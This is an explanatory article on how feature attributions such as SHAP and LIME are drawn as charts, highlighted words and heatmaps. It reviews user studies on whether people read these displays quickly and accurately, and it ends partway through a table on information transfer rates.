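# Charts, highlights and heatmaps of feature attributions, and whether they help people interpret AI explanations faster

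## What a feature attribution is, how it is drawn, and what "quick to interpret" can mean

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input to an AI model, showing how much that input contributed to a particular prediction. The inputs are called features. For a model that estimates house prices, the features might be the number of rooms, the location and the local crime rate. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, they are the words of the review, and for a model that recognises birds, they are the pixels or patches of a photograph. Many current models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, use attributions to show users which features mattered.

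Software usually shows feature attributions as a bar chart, coloured words in a text or a coloured overlay on an image, rather than as bare numbers. People who write about these displays often say that readers can interpret them quickly. That claim is about people, so only experiments with people can settle it.

### From a prediction to a set of numbers

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition of a feature attribution as a list of K scores for a given model at a given input with K features. Some methods allow negative scores for features that pushed the prediction down, while others allow only scores of zero or more. Sorting the scores ranks the features. Under this definition, the scores alone do not let anyone work out what the model would predict for a different input.

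The terminology for feature attributions is inconsistent. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list saliency maps, sensitivity maps, feature importance, feature relevance and extractive rationales among the names for roughly the same thing. Some of these names suggest the scores and others suggest a picture of the scores, so it is easy to credit the scores with the picture's merits, or the reverse.

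Two methods of computing the scores are common in experiments with readers. One is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. As Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, the software generates many randomly altered copies of the input, for instance a review with some of its words deleted, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results and uses that model's weights as the attributions. Danilevsky and colleagues also note an ongoing concern that the simple model and the original may reach their predictions by completely different mechanisms.

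The other method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an idea from game theory. Suppose several players earn a payoff together and want to divide it fairly. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what he or she adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. For a feature *i* out of a full set *N* the formula is

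$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to that particular group, and the fraction in front is the share of joining orders in which *i* arrives just after that group.

What makes SHAP values convenient to draw is that they add up. Counting starts from the base value, which is the model's average prediction, and the values of all the features account for the whole distance from there to the prediction in hand:

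prediction = base value + sum of SHAP values

A house-price model might have an average prediction of 200, in thousands. If the SHAP values for one house are +30 for rooms, +15 for location and −10 for crime, the model's prediction for that house is 200 + 30 + 15 − 10 = 235. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) expresses this sum in general form as a constant plus a weighted sum of features that are either present or absent, and classes LIME as an additive method of the same kind.

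The +30 for rooms could be the average of two different effects. Suppose the estimate rises from 200 to 226 when the model is given only the number of rooms, to 211 when it is given only the location, and to 245 when it is given both, because extra rooms are worth more in a good neighbourhood. Crime lowers the estimate by 10 regardless of the other features. Rooms then add 26 if they come before location and 34 if they come after it. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the average is 30. The same calculation gives 15 for location. The extra 8 that comes only from having both features is split equally between the two averages, and it can't be recovered from the three SHAP values, however they are drawn.

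Three features form eight possible groups to evaluate, and thirty form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups. However, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that a variant called TreeSHAP efficiently computes exact values for models made of decision trees.

*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that a SHAP value is a contribution compared with the average prediction for the dataset. So +30 for rooms means that this house's number of rooms raised the model's estimate by 30,000, averaged in the way just described. It does not mean that building another room would add 30,000 to the price.

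### One set of numbers, several visual forms

A visual form is a way of drawing the numbers, chosen after the method that produces them. Danilevsky and colleagues treat the two separately because AI scientists and engineers typically derive the "raw explanation", while user interface designers should ideally present it. The plainest visual form is a table.

| | Thousands |
|---|---|
| Base value | 200 |
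| Rooms | +30 |
| Location | +15 |
| Crime | −10 |
| Prediction | 235 |

A bar chart of the same explanation has a vertical line at zero. The bar for rooms runs 30 units to the right, the bar for location beneath it runs 15 units to the right, and the bar for crime runs 10 units to the left, often in another colour. The base value and the prediction have no bars, so the designer has to print them next to the chart or leave them out. Waterfall plots and force plots avoid this by starting the first bar from the base value. Written as a sentence, the explanation might be: "The model estimates 235,000 for this house; it starts from an average of 200,000, adds 30,000 for the rooms and 15,000 for the location, and takes off 10,000 for crime." All three versions contain the same facts if the chart includes the two printed numbers.

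Attributions for text are usually shown by highlighting words. The software prints the original text and puts a coloured background behind each word, stronger where the attribution is higher. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) keep the hue fixed and use the score to set the saturation, so a word with a score of 0.5 gets a clear red and a word with 0.25 a paler one. A cruder version only marks words as important or unimportant. Highlighting shows each score in its place in the text, which a bar chart of words does not, but a long word gets a larger patch of colour than a short one with the same score. The designer also has to decide what counts as one unit, since one score for the phrase "not good" may be more useful than separate scores for "not" and "good". *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users set the size of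 the units themselves.

For images, the usual form is a heatmap, or saliency map, a layer of colour over the picture that shows which regions have high attribution. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people with no technical training, describes the typical version as a sequence of colours that codes each pixel's score. When the feature is a group of pixels that makes up an object, such as a car, designers may draw an outline or a box around the object instead. Heatmaps generally don't include numbers, so a reader can see that a bird's beak is redder than its wing but not that it contributed, say, twice as much.

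Good attributions can still be unusable if they are drawn badly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* deals with SHAP and LIME displays that fail when the text runs from right to left.

### Who says that the pictures are quick to read

Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on explaining language-processing models. By the counts in their table, 33 of the papers used some kind of saliency display, such as highlighted words, including all 29 that explained predictions by the importance of features. The reviewers say these displays are popular because they are visual and "can be easily understood by different types of end users." They also call a heatmap more user-friendly than the raw scores behind it.

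The claim is about ease, which is related to speed but not the same, and it comes with no measurement of either. Of the 50 papers in the survey, 32 had no standardized evaluation of their explanations or only an informal one. Nine had people evaluate the explanations, using between one and 25 people. The popularity of highlighting in this literature therefore reflects what researchers found natural to draw, and is only weak evidence of how well it works for readers.

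Participants in the study behind *EUCA* commented more directly on speed. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area and showed them printed cards with twelve forms of explanation for four tasks: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and learning to recognise birds. The cards showed feature attribution as a bar chart for tabular data and as a colour map or boxes for images. One participant said of the bird pictures that "you can see very clearly at your first sight" how to recognise the bird. Another called the bar chart for the house "really clear information that people understand instantly." The researchers report that all participants understood feature attribution intuitively, and participants selected it in 143 of 248 cases.

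These remarks describe how quick the cards felt to read, and nobody timed the reading. A researcher had walked each participant through the cards and answered questions before the participant chose among them, and whole sessions took a little over an hour. "Instantly" therefore describes the impression of someone who already knew what the card meant. The cards also held placeholder content that the researchers had made up by hand, so participants weren't reading the output of a real, possibly messy model. The remarks still have some value, because people who find a display tiresome will probably not use it.

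The same interviews also contain contrary evidence. The participant who had praised the bird highlights for being clear at first sight did not want them when the AI's answer clashed with their own, and asked instead for "more precise text" that would point out the important parts. Several participants read the bars correctly but mistook the attributions for causes, as a reader could with the +30 for rooms. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction and concluded that changing their diet would do more good than going to the gym. Another decided to concentrate on blood sugar alone, as if it were unrelated to calories. Only a few participants could interpret a two-dimensional heatmap showing how two features jointly affect a prediction.

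The claim also circulates with two citations, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) for graphs and "Scott et al. (2018)" for highlights, and both are hard to match to a source. The best-known 2018 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules. Jin and colleagues list it under decision rules, apart from LIME and SHAP. The Anchors paper includes a timed user study, but it proposes rules in words rather than graphs. "Scott" may be Scott M. Lundberg, the first author of the SHAP paper, cited by his first name. A 2018 work by Lundberg and colleagues does exist, since *The Need for Standardized Explainability* and *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of tutoring conversations, both cite one. It is unconfirmed whether that is the work behind the citation and whether it contains the claim.

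The word "graphs" can mean charts, such as the bars for the house, or networks of nodes and links. The "attribution graph" in *Summit* (2019) is the second kind, a diagram of connected units inside an image-recognition model. A finding about one kind would be of little use in judging the other.

### Why a picture might be quicker than words

There is a serious psychological case for the claim, and it is much older than explainable AI. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguish two ways a diagram and a text can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if readers can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The table, the annotated bar chart and the sentence about the house are informationally equivalent,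 and the question is whether they are also computationally equivalent.

On this account, the difference lies mostly in search. A reader who needs two facts that are far apart in a text has to remember one while looking for the other. A diagram organizes information by location, so related facts can be placed together. Larkin and Simon illustrated this with a school physics problem about finding the ratio of two weights in a system of three pulleys and several ropes. They wrote the problem as a list of formal statements and gave a simulated problem solver four rules of mechanics and a simple policy for moving its attention down the list. The solver took seven steps to reach the answer and had to examine 138 elements. When the same facts were organized by location instead, as in a sketch, each step needed only information at the current location or next to it. The solver had at most two neighbouring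 locations to try, and its few false starts failed immediately.

These are counts of operations in a model, and no one timed people solving the problems. In the model, the diagram also has an advantage only if the solver has suitable rules. Larkin and Simon compare a chess expert, who "sees" an open file on the board, with a beginner, who sees some empty squares. They suspect that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for drawing conclusions from them. The blog post *problem representation* (2014) quotes the same article's caution that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but nothing ensures that those are the inferences the task requires.

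In the house example, a reader who wants to learn from the sentence which feature mattered most has to compare the three amounts. On the chart, the reader can see which bar is longest, and Larkin and Simon give maxima as an example of what people readily recognise on a graph but not in a table of coordinates. Three amounts are quick to compare, though, so if this account is right, the chart's advantage should be small here and grow with the number of features. It should also depend on the question, because the words "takes off 10,000 for crime" answer "what did crime do to the price?" about as directly as possible.

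Recognising the longest bar is one thing and judging how much longer it is another. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, asked how accurately people extract quantities from graphs. The authors, two statisticians at Bell Laboratories, listed ten elementary visual judgments and ranked them from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along scales that are not aligned
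3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They then tested part of the ranking. In one experiment, people saw bar charts with two bars or segments marked and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Some charts let them compare positions on one scale, while in others the segments floated at different heights, so people could compare only their lengths. Average errors were 40 to 250 per cent larger for length than for position. In a second experiment, people made similar estimates from bar charts and pie charts, and their errors were nearly twice as large when judging the angles of the pies. Each analysis included 51 people. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, again found position best, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Lecture slides by Koop (2022) quote another team that replicated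 the original study of position, length and angle.

A bar chart puts attribution scores on a common scale, which is at the top of the ranking. Word highlighting and heatmaps use shading or colour saturation, which are at the bottom. The authors based that bottom place on their own reasoning and earlier psychophysics, because neither experiment included colour. Attribution bars can also be harder to compare than ordinary bars. The bar for crime runs to the left of zero and the bar for location to the right, so a reader who wants to know which counted for more has to compare lengths on opposite sides, which is less accurate than comparing positions on the same side.

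Highlighting text puts each score at its word, which on Larkin and Simon's account saves search. But it shows the score through shading, which Cleveland and McGill ranked last for accuracy. Readers might therefore find the important words quickly but misjudge how important they are. Neither work can establish that people will read attributions quickly, because Larkin and Simon counted steps in a simulation, and Cleveland and McGill asked people for quick visual judgments but scored only the errors.

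### Quicker than what, and quicker at what

If people who see a heatmap do better in an experiment than people who see only the AI's answer, the result may count in favour of heatmaps. It doesn't show that the visual form helped, because the two groups had different information. A sentence naming the same region of the image might have helped just as much. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared attributions with a "placebo explanation" in a large experiment. The attributions were of marginal use to people making decisions, and in certain cases the decisions got worse. This is evidence against the assumption that attributions always help, but it doesn't show whether drawing the same attributions differently would have led to better or worse decisions.

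To test the effect of form, an experimenter has to keep the content the same and change only the presentation. One way is to compare two pictures, such as coloured words and a bar chart of the same scores. Another is to compare a picture with a verbal explanation of the same content. "Quick to interpret" usually suggests this second comparison, but it is easy to give the two versions different content. A typical verbal explanation, "the estimate is high mainly because of the number of rooms," leaves out the location, the crime rate, the base value and every figure. If people read it faster than the chart but learn less, the missing content could explain both results. The opposite problem arises when a designer compares a bare heatmap with a paragraph that explains what the marked region means, because the paragraph contains more information.

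The amount of content alone measurably affects how long people take. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Narayanan and colleagues gave 600 crowdworkers explanations in the form of rules and varied their complexity. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, and additional rules or new terms did so much more than repeated terms. Formulas for the complexity of an explanation do not measure differences in form. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, and find that the computable versions measure its size in one way or another. The bar chart, the table and the sentence about the house are equally complex by a measure that counts features, since each has three.

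"Quick" can describe how soon a person takes in the information on the page, or how soon they accept the AI's answer, reject it or give their own. Most experiments record response time, the time from seeing a question or case to answering it. This includes reading the case, looking at the AI's answer, looking at the explanation (or skipping it), deciding and clicking. If a group with highlights is four seconds faster, we can't tell from response time alone whether the colours were easy to read or let people skip most of the text.

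Some experimenters instead show the explanation for a fixed time, then remove it and ask what the person got from it. Good answers after a very short exposure show that people can pick up at least that much at a glance. This method tests reading more cleanly than response time does, but it is unlike most real use, where the chart stays available. Readers also differ in how much time they have. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) notes that a layperson may have little time for an explanation that a data scientist would willingly study.

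Accuracy also comes in more than one kind. A person can correctly read that rooms contributed most to the estimate and wrongly conclude that adding another room would raise the price by 30,000. A person can also read a chart perfectly and still accept a false prediction. Accepting an AI's wrong answer is called over-reliance, and it can make response times look excellent. Suppose the house in the example has a cracked foundation that the model has no data on. A buyer glances at the three bars and correctly reads that rooms and location pushed the estimate up and crime pulled it down. The buyer finds this sensible and within a few seconds accepts 235,000, which is wrong because it doesn't account for the foundation.

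## Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots of SHAP values

Software usually draws the SHAP values for a single prediction as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. All three can show the same numbers but arrange them differently, so a reader has to look for different things in each to answer the same question. For the house in the previous section, the base value was 200, the SHAP values were +30 for rooms, +15 for location and −10 for crime, and the prediction was 235, all in thousands.

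### The same house on three charts

On a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended, rather than at zero as on the bar chart, and thin lines connect the bars. The standard version is read from the bottom up. If crime is at the bottom, its bar runs left from the base value of 200 to 190. The bars for location and rooms then run right, the first to 205 and the second to the prediction of 235.

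A force plot is a horizontal strip. Features that raised the estimate lie end to end on the left of the prediction, and those that lowered it lie on the right, so the two groups seem to push against each other. A mark on the scale shows the base value, but no segment starts there. In the example, the base value of 200 falls inside the segment for location.

| | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
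|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (+30) | 0 to 30 | 205 to 235 | 205 to 235 |
| Location (+15) | 0 to 15 | 190 to 205 | 190 to 205 |
| Crime (−10) | 0 to −10 | 200 to 190 | 245 to 235 |
| Base value | not drawn | start of the first bar | mark on the scale |
| Prediction | not drawn | end of the last bar | where the two groups meet |

A reader ranks the features on the bar chart by comparing where the bars end. The bars of a waterfall plot start at different places, so the reader has to compare their lengths, which Cleveland and McGill found people do less accurately. The force plot also requires comparing lengths, and it shows a small contribution as a sliver with hardly any room for the feature's name. If the software has sorted the features by size, the reader can see the rank from their order and hardly needs to compare the bars.

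The sign of a contribution is easy to find on a bar chart, because it depends only on which side of the zero line the bar is on. On a waterfall plot, the reader needs to know which way a bar runs, and colour usually shows this, with red for increases and blue for decreases. The force plot uses the same colours but puts increases on the left, where the bar chart puts decreases.

The charts differ most when the reader wants the combined effect of two features. To combine location and rooms on the bar chart, the reader has to read off 30 and 15 and add them. On the waterfall plot, the two bars are adjacent and together stretch from 190 to 235, so the reader can see their combined effect as a single distance of 45. Crime and rooms are harder to combine because the bar for location lies between them. The reader has to measure the two bars separately and subtract one from the other, as on the bar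 chart.

### An experiment with the three charts

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether people understand the more elaborate charts better. They expected that people would, and that more experienced readers would gain the most. They trained a model on 1970s census data to predict Boston house prices from twelve features, such as the number of rooms, the crime rate and the tax rate. Then they drew the SHAP values for each of two randomly chosen houses.

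Every participant saw two of the three charts, one for each house, and answered the same nine questions about both. The researchers varied which charts people saw and the order of the charts and houses. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and required at least a bachelor's degree. Of the 284 participants, 267 passed the attention checks. The median session lasted just under 25 minutes, including questionnaires.

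Two of the nine questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the predicted price. Four were about sign, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative impact. The other three were about additivity. One asked for the combined effect of two features, and two asked which features together would raise the price above a given amount.

The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which gives its results as log-odds. The following figures are the regression estimates converted into a typical participant's chance of a correct answer, with the effect of order averaged out. They are not raw scores.

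| Question type | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot did clearly worse on the importance questions, which were the easiest, and it also scored lowest on additivity. The waterfall plot seems to have done slightly better than the bar chart on additivity, but the regression coefficients for that difference were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A typical participant got about half of the sign and additivity questions wrong whichever chart they saw. Two problematic questions, discussed below, account for part of that, but it is still a poor result for charts meant to be read quickly.

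People generally did better with their second chart, and the force plot's disadvantage showed up mostly when it came first. Those who saw it second had already answered questions about another house using a bar chart or a waterfall plot, which may have taught them what to look for. People also did somewhat better on sign and additivity with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart when the waterfall plot came second. This could mean that a little practice helps people read it, though nine questions on one earlier chart are not much practice to judge from.

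Response times differed only slightly between the charts. Additivity questions took longer than the others, and the force plot was significantly slower on the importance questions but not on the other two types. People also made clearly more mistakes with the force plot on the importance questions, so the extra time did not come with greater accuracy. Collaris and colleagues did not find either the bar chart or the waterfall plot faster than the other. Since response times include more than reading the chart, a small difference in reading time could easily have gone undetected.

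Participants' opinions of the charts roughly matched their scores. They rated the force plot as less informative than the bar chart, but their ratings of the bar chart and the waterfall plot did not differ significantly. People who found their chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly.

### Why drawing the sum helped so little

The waterfall plot was designed to show that the contributions add up, and a third of the questions were about adding them up. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra information gives readers more to process, which cancels the benefit.

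Another possible reason is the layout of the chart. A waterfall plot shows the sum of all the features and the running total after each bar, but it shows the combined effect of two particular features only if they are neighbours. Twelve features form 66 pairs, of which only 11 are neighbours. For the other 55, the reader has to read two values and add them, as on the bar chart. The experiment's question about a pair also offered four price ranges as answers, so a rough estimate from either chart could be enough. If this explanation is right, the waterfall plot would do better on a question such as "how did the model get from the average to this price?", but none of the experiment's nine questions was of that kind.

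One of the two questions with especially low scores asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", just as the +30 for rooms doesn't show how much another room would add, but 91 per cent of participants expected the prediction to rise or fall. The researchers suspect that many relied on common sense about the world, such as the idea that more crime must lower prices, instead of answering about the model. None of the three charts shows how the prediction changes as a feature changes.

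The other low-scoring question asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount. Participants answered using checkboxes for all twelve features, and many apparently missed the word "minimal". Without that requirement, 52 per cent would have been right, about the usual score for an additivity question.

The wording of this question is also technically awkward, because it asks what the price would be if the model considered only the chosen features. Suppose the target for the example house is 228. Adding the SHAP value for rooms to the base value gives 230, so rooms alone seem to be enough to reach the target. But the model estimates only 226 when given just the number of rooms, because part of the +30 comes from the combination with a good location. A reader can therefore add the values on the chart correctly and still be wrong about the model. Leaving out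 both low-scoring questions made no substantial difference to the comparison of the charts.

### The redesigned charts and the expert readers

Some features of the standard charts seem likely to confuse people for reasons unrelated to additivity. The waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, which few people are used to, and the force plot puts increases on the left, where people don't expect them. Collaris and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with a waterfall plot that reads from top to bottom and a force plot with increases on the right, so that the features seem to pull on the base value instead of pushing it. The questions and procedure stayed the same, and 279 new participants passed the attention check.

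The redesign brought no notable improvement. People in the follow-up did slightly worse overall, mainly on the importance questions, and relatively better on the sign questions. The force plot no longer looked much worse than the other charts, but the statistical evidence that the new design had helped it was weak. The evidence against force plots is therefore strongest for the standard version, shown to people who have not just practised on another chart. In both studies, the force plot arranged features along a horizontal line while the other two charts stacked them vertically, so some of its disadvantage may come from that layout rather than from the idea of opposing forces.

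The researchers had also expected people with better visual skills or more knowledge of AI to benefit from the complex charts, but they found no such benefit, even with the 546 participants of both studies combined. People who knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. People with higher cognitive skill scores did somewhat better on additivity with the bar chart, but this advantage vanished or reversed with the waterfall plot. All of these traits were self-reported, and the cognitive skill items asked mostly whether people enjoy hard thinking rather than whether they are good at it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for people with real training.

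Based on these results, Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots for explaining single predictions. They tested only one task, pricing houses, which most adults know something about. Someone reading a chart of blood values could not rely on common sense in the same way, which could help or hurt their understanding. The participants all had degrees and were paid to answer a quiz, so they probably scored higher than a hurried bank customer would. Most importantly for the question of speed, nobody in either study received the explanation as text or a table. The experiment can therefore rank the three charts, but it can't show whether a sentence with the same figures would have been quicker or slower to understand.

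### What data scientists made of the charts

People who build models for a living ought to be the best readers of these charts. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how they use the SHAP software and a second explanation tool, which draws charts of generalized additive models. These models compute a separate contribution for each feature and add them up, so their workings can be plotted directly.

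The researchers first watched eleven data scientists work with one of the tools and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as might happen if somebody filled in missing ages with the average. This produced a conspicuous spike in the predictions at 38, but only four of the eleven noticed the problem. One participant saw the spike, admitted to not knowing why it was there, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants spotted 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

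One of them had particular trouble with the force plot and asked, about judging the size of each feature, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" This difficulty is to be expected from a chart that gives readers only lengths to compare. The same person said that such charts "are made to make me think fast" although every detail in them requires slow thinking.

A survey of 197 data scientists followed. When asked what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, 5.6 per cent of respondents gave an accurate description and another 16.4 per cent a partly accurate one. Roughly a quarter repeated the axis label, and 54.6 per cent did not understand the axis at all. In many of the wrong answers, respondents mistook the scores for the model's predictions, which is like reading the +30 for rooms as a price of 30,000. These figures combine results for the two tools, so they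 describe charts of feature contributions in general, not only those made with SHAP.

For about half of the participants, Kaur and colleagues swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident in their own understanding, and they gave the model similar ratings for readiness to use.

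Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less demanding. This doesn't show which chart design is better, because the two tools explained different models and came with different sets of plots. More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. By contrast, AI knowledge gave no benefit in the housing study. The most likely reason is that years of working with models differ from the general familiarity that online participants report, though the two studies also asked different questions.

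### Quick answers from the charts

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, also measured time. It gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income model. One group had ready-made SHAP charts. A control group had the data and the model but no built-in explanations, so its members had to find or write code for anything they wanted to see, though they could use some hints.

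| | SHAP charts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 4.6 minutes | 19.7 minutes |
| Correct answers | 42% | 59% |

The people with charts were about four times as fast and 17 percentage points less accurate. The control group spent part of its time writing code, which may have taught them about the data, so the time difference doesn't measure how much faster charts are to read. The comparison does show that people with charts stopped early, with an answer that seemed good enough, instead of searching for the best one. The researchers call this satisficing, a term from the study of decision-making.

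In one of their questions, participants saw the contributions for one person, with the prediction cropped out, and had to work out whether the model put that person above or below $50,000. The right answer was "above", because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. But the large negative intercept, the constant from which the model's sum starts, could tempt participants to answer "below". Someone who looks only at that bar will answer quickly but wrongly. Getting the right answer requires adding up all the bars, which people do slowly, as the response times in the housing study also indicate.

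Other groups in the experiment used interactive tools that let them filter the data and change a feature's value to see what happened. Kaur and colleagues had hoped this would make people think more carefully. These participants reported more mental effort than those with the static charts but were no more accurate.

### Adding words to the bars

A bar for −10 is only easy to understand if the reader knows which outcome it counts towards. For a loan decision, the software could show each feature's contribution to the chance of approval or to the chance of refusal. The bars would have the same lengths but point in opposite directions. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, investigated adding verbal labels to such displays and using positive framing, which means always counting contributions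 towards the outcome that the user regards as positive. With positive framing, an applicant would see a low income as a bar that reduces the chance of approval, even after a refusal.

Both ideas address a difficulty for participants in the housing study, who missed about half of the questions on sign. A label such as "lowers the estimate by 10,000" saves the reader from working out what a blue bar on the left means. Positive framing is harder to apply to house prices, because a seller would welcome the +30 for rooms but a buyer would not.

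A small study suggests that written explanations may help too. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik showed 16 people SHAP values for loan requests in a table with red and green cells and in summary charts, with short written explanations that appeared when they pointed at something. Several liked the text, and one said the graph was hard to understand without it. Even so, six participants did worse than random guessing when predicting the model's output for new requests. Every participant had the text, so the study cannot show how much it contributed.

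### Charts with unreadable labels

All of these experiments depended on people being able to read the feature names. In languages written from right to left, the names were often unreadable until recently. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* traces the fault to Matplotlib, the plotting library that draws the labels for both SHAP and LIME charts. Older versions put the letters in the wrong order. They also failed to join the letters of Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which change shape depending on their neighbours. Hebrew letters don't join, so only their order was wrong.

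To measure the damage, the researchers drew 200 feature words in each language as they would appear on a chart and ran text-recognition software on the result. They calculated the error rate as the number of characters they would have to change in the software's output to get back to the original word, divided by that word's length. A rate of 0 means the software recovered the word perfectly, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost nothing.

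| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.147 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.344 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, therefore fixed most of the problem. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come largely from the recognition software, which makes a similar number of mistakes on correctly drawn words. But the update broke a popular workaround. Many programmers had been reversing the text themselves before passing it to the library, and the new version reverses it again. Their charts become unreadable, with error rates of 0.815 or more, and no warning appears.

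On a waterfall plot, a garbled label makes it hard to tell which feature a value belongs to. The problem is worse on a force plot, because the names have to fit inside the coloured segments. Correcting the lettering doesn't change the layout, so bars and forces still run from left to right. The study doesn't show whether this slows down people who read from right to left, because it tested the labels with software and had no human readers.

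## Highlighted words and the speed of labelling texts

The experiments on SHAP charts compared charts with each other or with the results of writing code. Experiments on highlighted text make a more direct comparison. Researchers ask people to sort texts into categories, colour some of the words for only some readers, and record everyone's times and answers. Companies pay for large amounts of this work, known as labelling or annotation, so saving even a second per text is worthwhile.

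### Three yellow words

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, gave two labelling tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories. In the other, they judged whether film reviews of 400 to 1,000 characters were positive or negative. Nine different workers labelled each text. The software randomly chose whether a worker saw plain text, three words highlighted by LIME, or three words highlighted by a simpler method called COVAR. Nine labels per text would give up to about 9,200 labels for the 1,024 reviews and 55,000 for the roughly 6,100 books. The paper doesn't state how many workers supplied them.

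The highlights explained the predictions of a simple model that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. The model was right for about 86 per cent of books and 87 per cent of reviews. COVAR, short for covariance, measures how strongly each word's presence varies with each category the model predicts across a large set of texts. In a new text, it highlights the words most closely tied to the predicted category. For example, it might highlight "hilarious" in a review that the model classifies as positive, because the word mostly occurs in such reviews. COVAR took 0.014 seconds per text and LIME took 0.75 seconds.

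Workers never saw the model's predictions or any on-screen sign that a model was involved. The text appeared only after they clicked a start button, which also started the timer.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, correct labels | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books, average time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
| Reviews, correct labels | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Reviews, average time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |

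People were faster and more accurate with highlights. COVAR reduced the average time by a quarter for reviews but only by about 6 per cent for books. (The paper's 33 per cent speedup for reviews measures how many a person can label in a given time.) At these rates, someone working without a break would label about 404 plain reviews an hour and get 315 right. With COVAR highlights, they would label about 541 and get 457 right. COVAR raised accuracy in all nine book categories and saved time in seven, but in one category people took more than a second longer.

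Nine seconds is too short to read these reviews in full, which would take roughly 18 to 45 seconds at an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second. Most workers must therefore have been skimming even without highlights, and the yellow words probably showed them where to look.

### Speed and accuracy in one number

Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and accuracy into a single measure, the information transfer rate:

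$$\text{ITR} = \frac{I(\text{human label};\ \text{reference label})}{\text{mean response time}}$$

The reference label can be either the true category or the model's prediction. The numerator, *I*, is the mutual information between the two sets of labels. It measures, in bits, how much a person's answer reduces the uncertainty about the reference label:

$$I = \sum_{h,r} p(h,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h,r)}{p(h)\,p(r)}$$

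Here *h* is the human label, *r* is the reference label and *p* is the share of texts with that label or pair of labels. Someone who labels every review "positive" gets half of a balanced set right but transfers no information, because the answer doesn't depend on the review.

If there are two equally common categories and a person is right with probability *q* in both, the formula reduces to

$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

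Suppose Anna takes 10 seconds per review and gets 90 per cent right, while Ben takes 6 seconds and gets 75 per cent right. Anna's answers carry 0.53 bits each, or 0.053 bits per second. Ben's carry 0.19 bits each, or 0.031 bits per second, so he transfers information more slowly even though he labels faster. He produces more correct labels per minute (7.5 against Anna's 5.4), but also more wrong ones (2.5 against 0.6), and nobody can tell from the labels alone which are wrong.

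In the experiment, the rates were as follows, in bits per second.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
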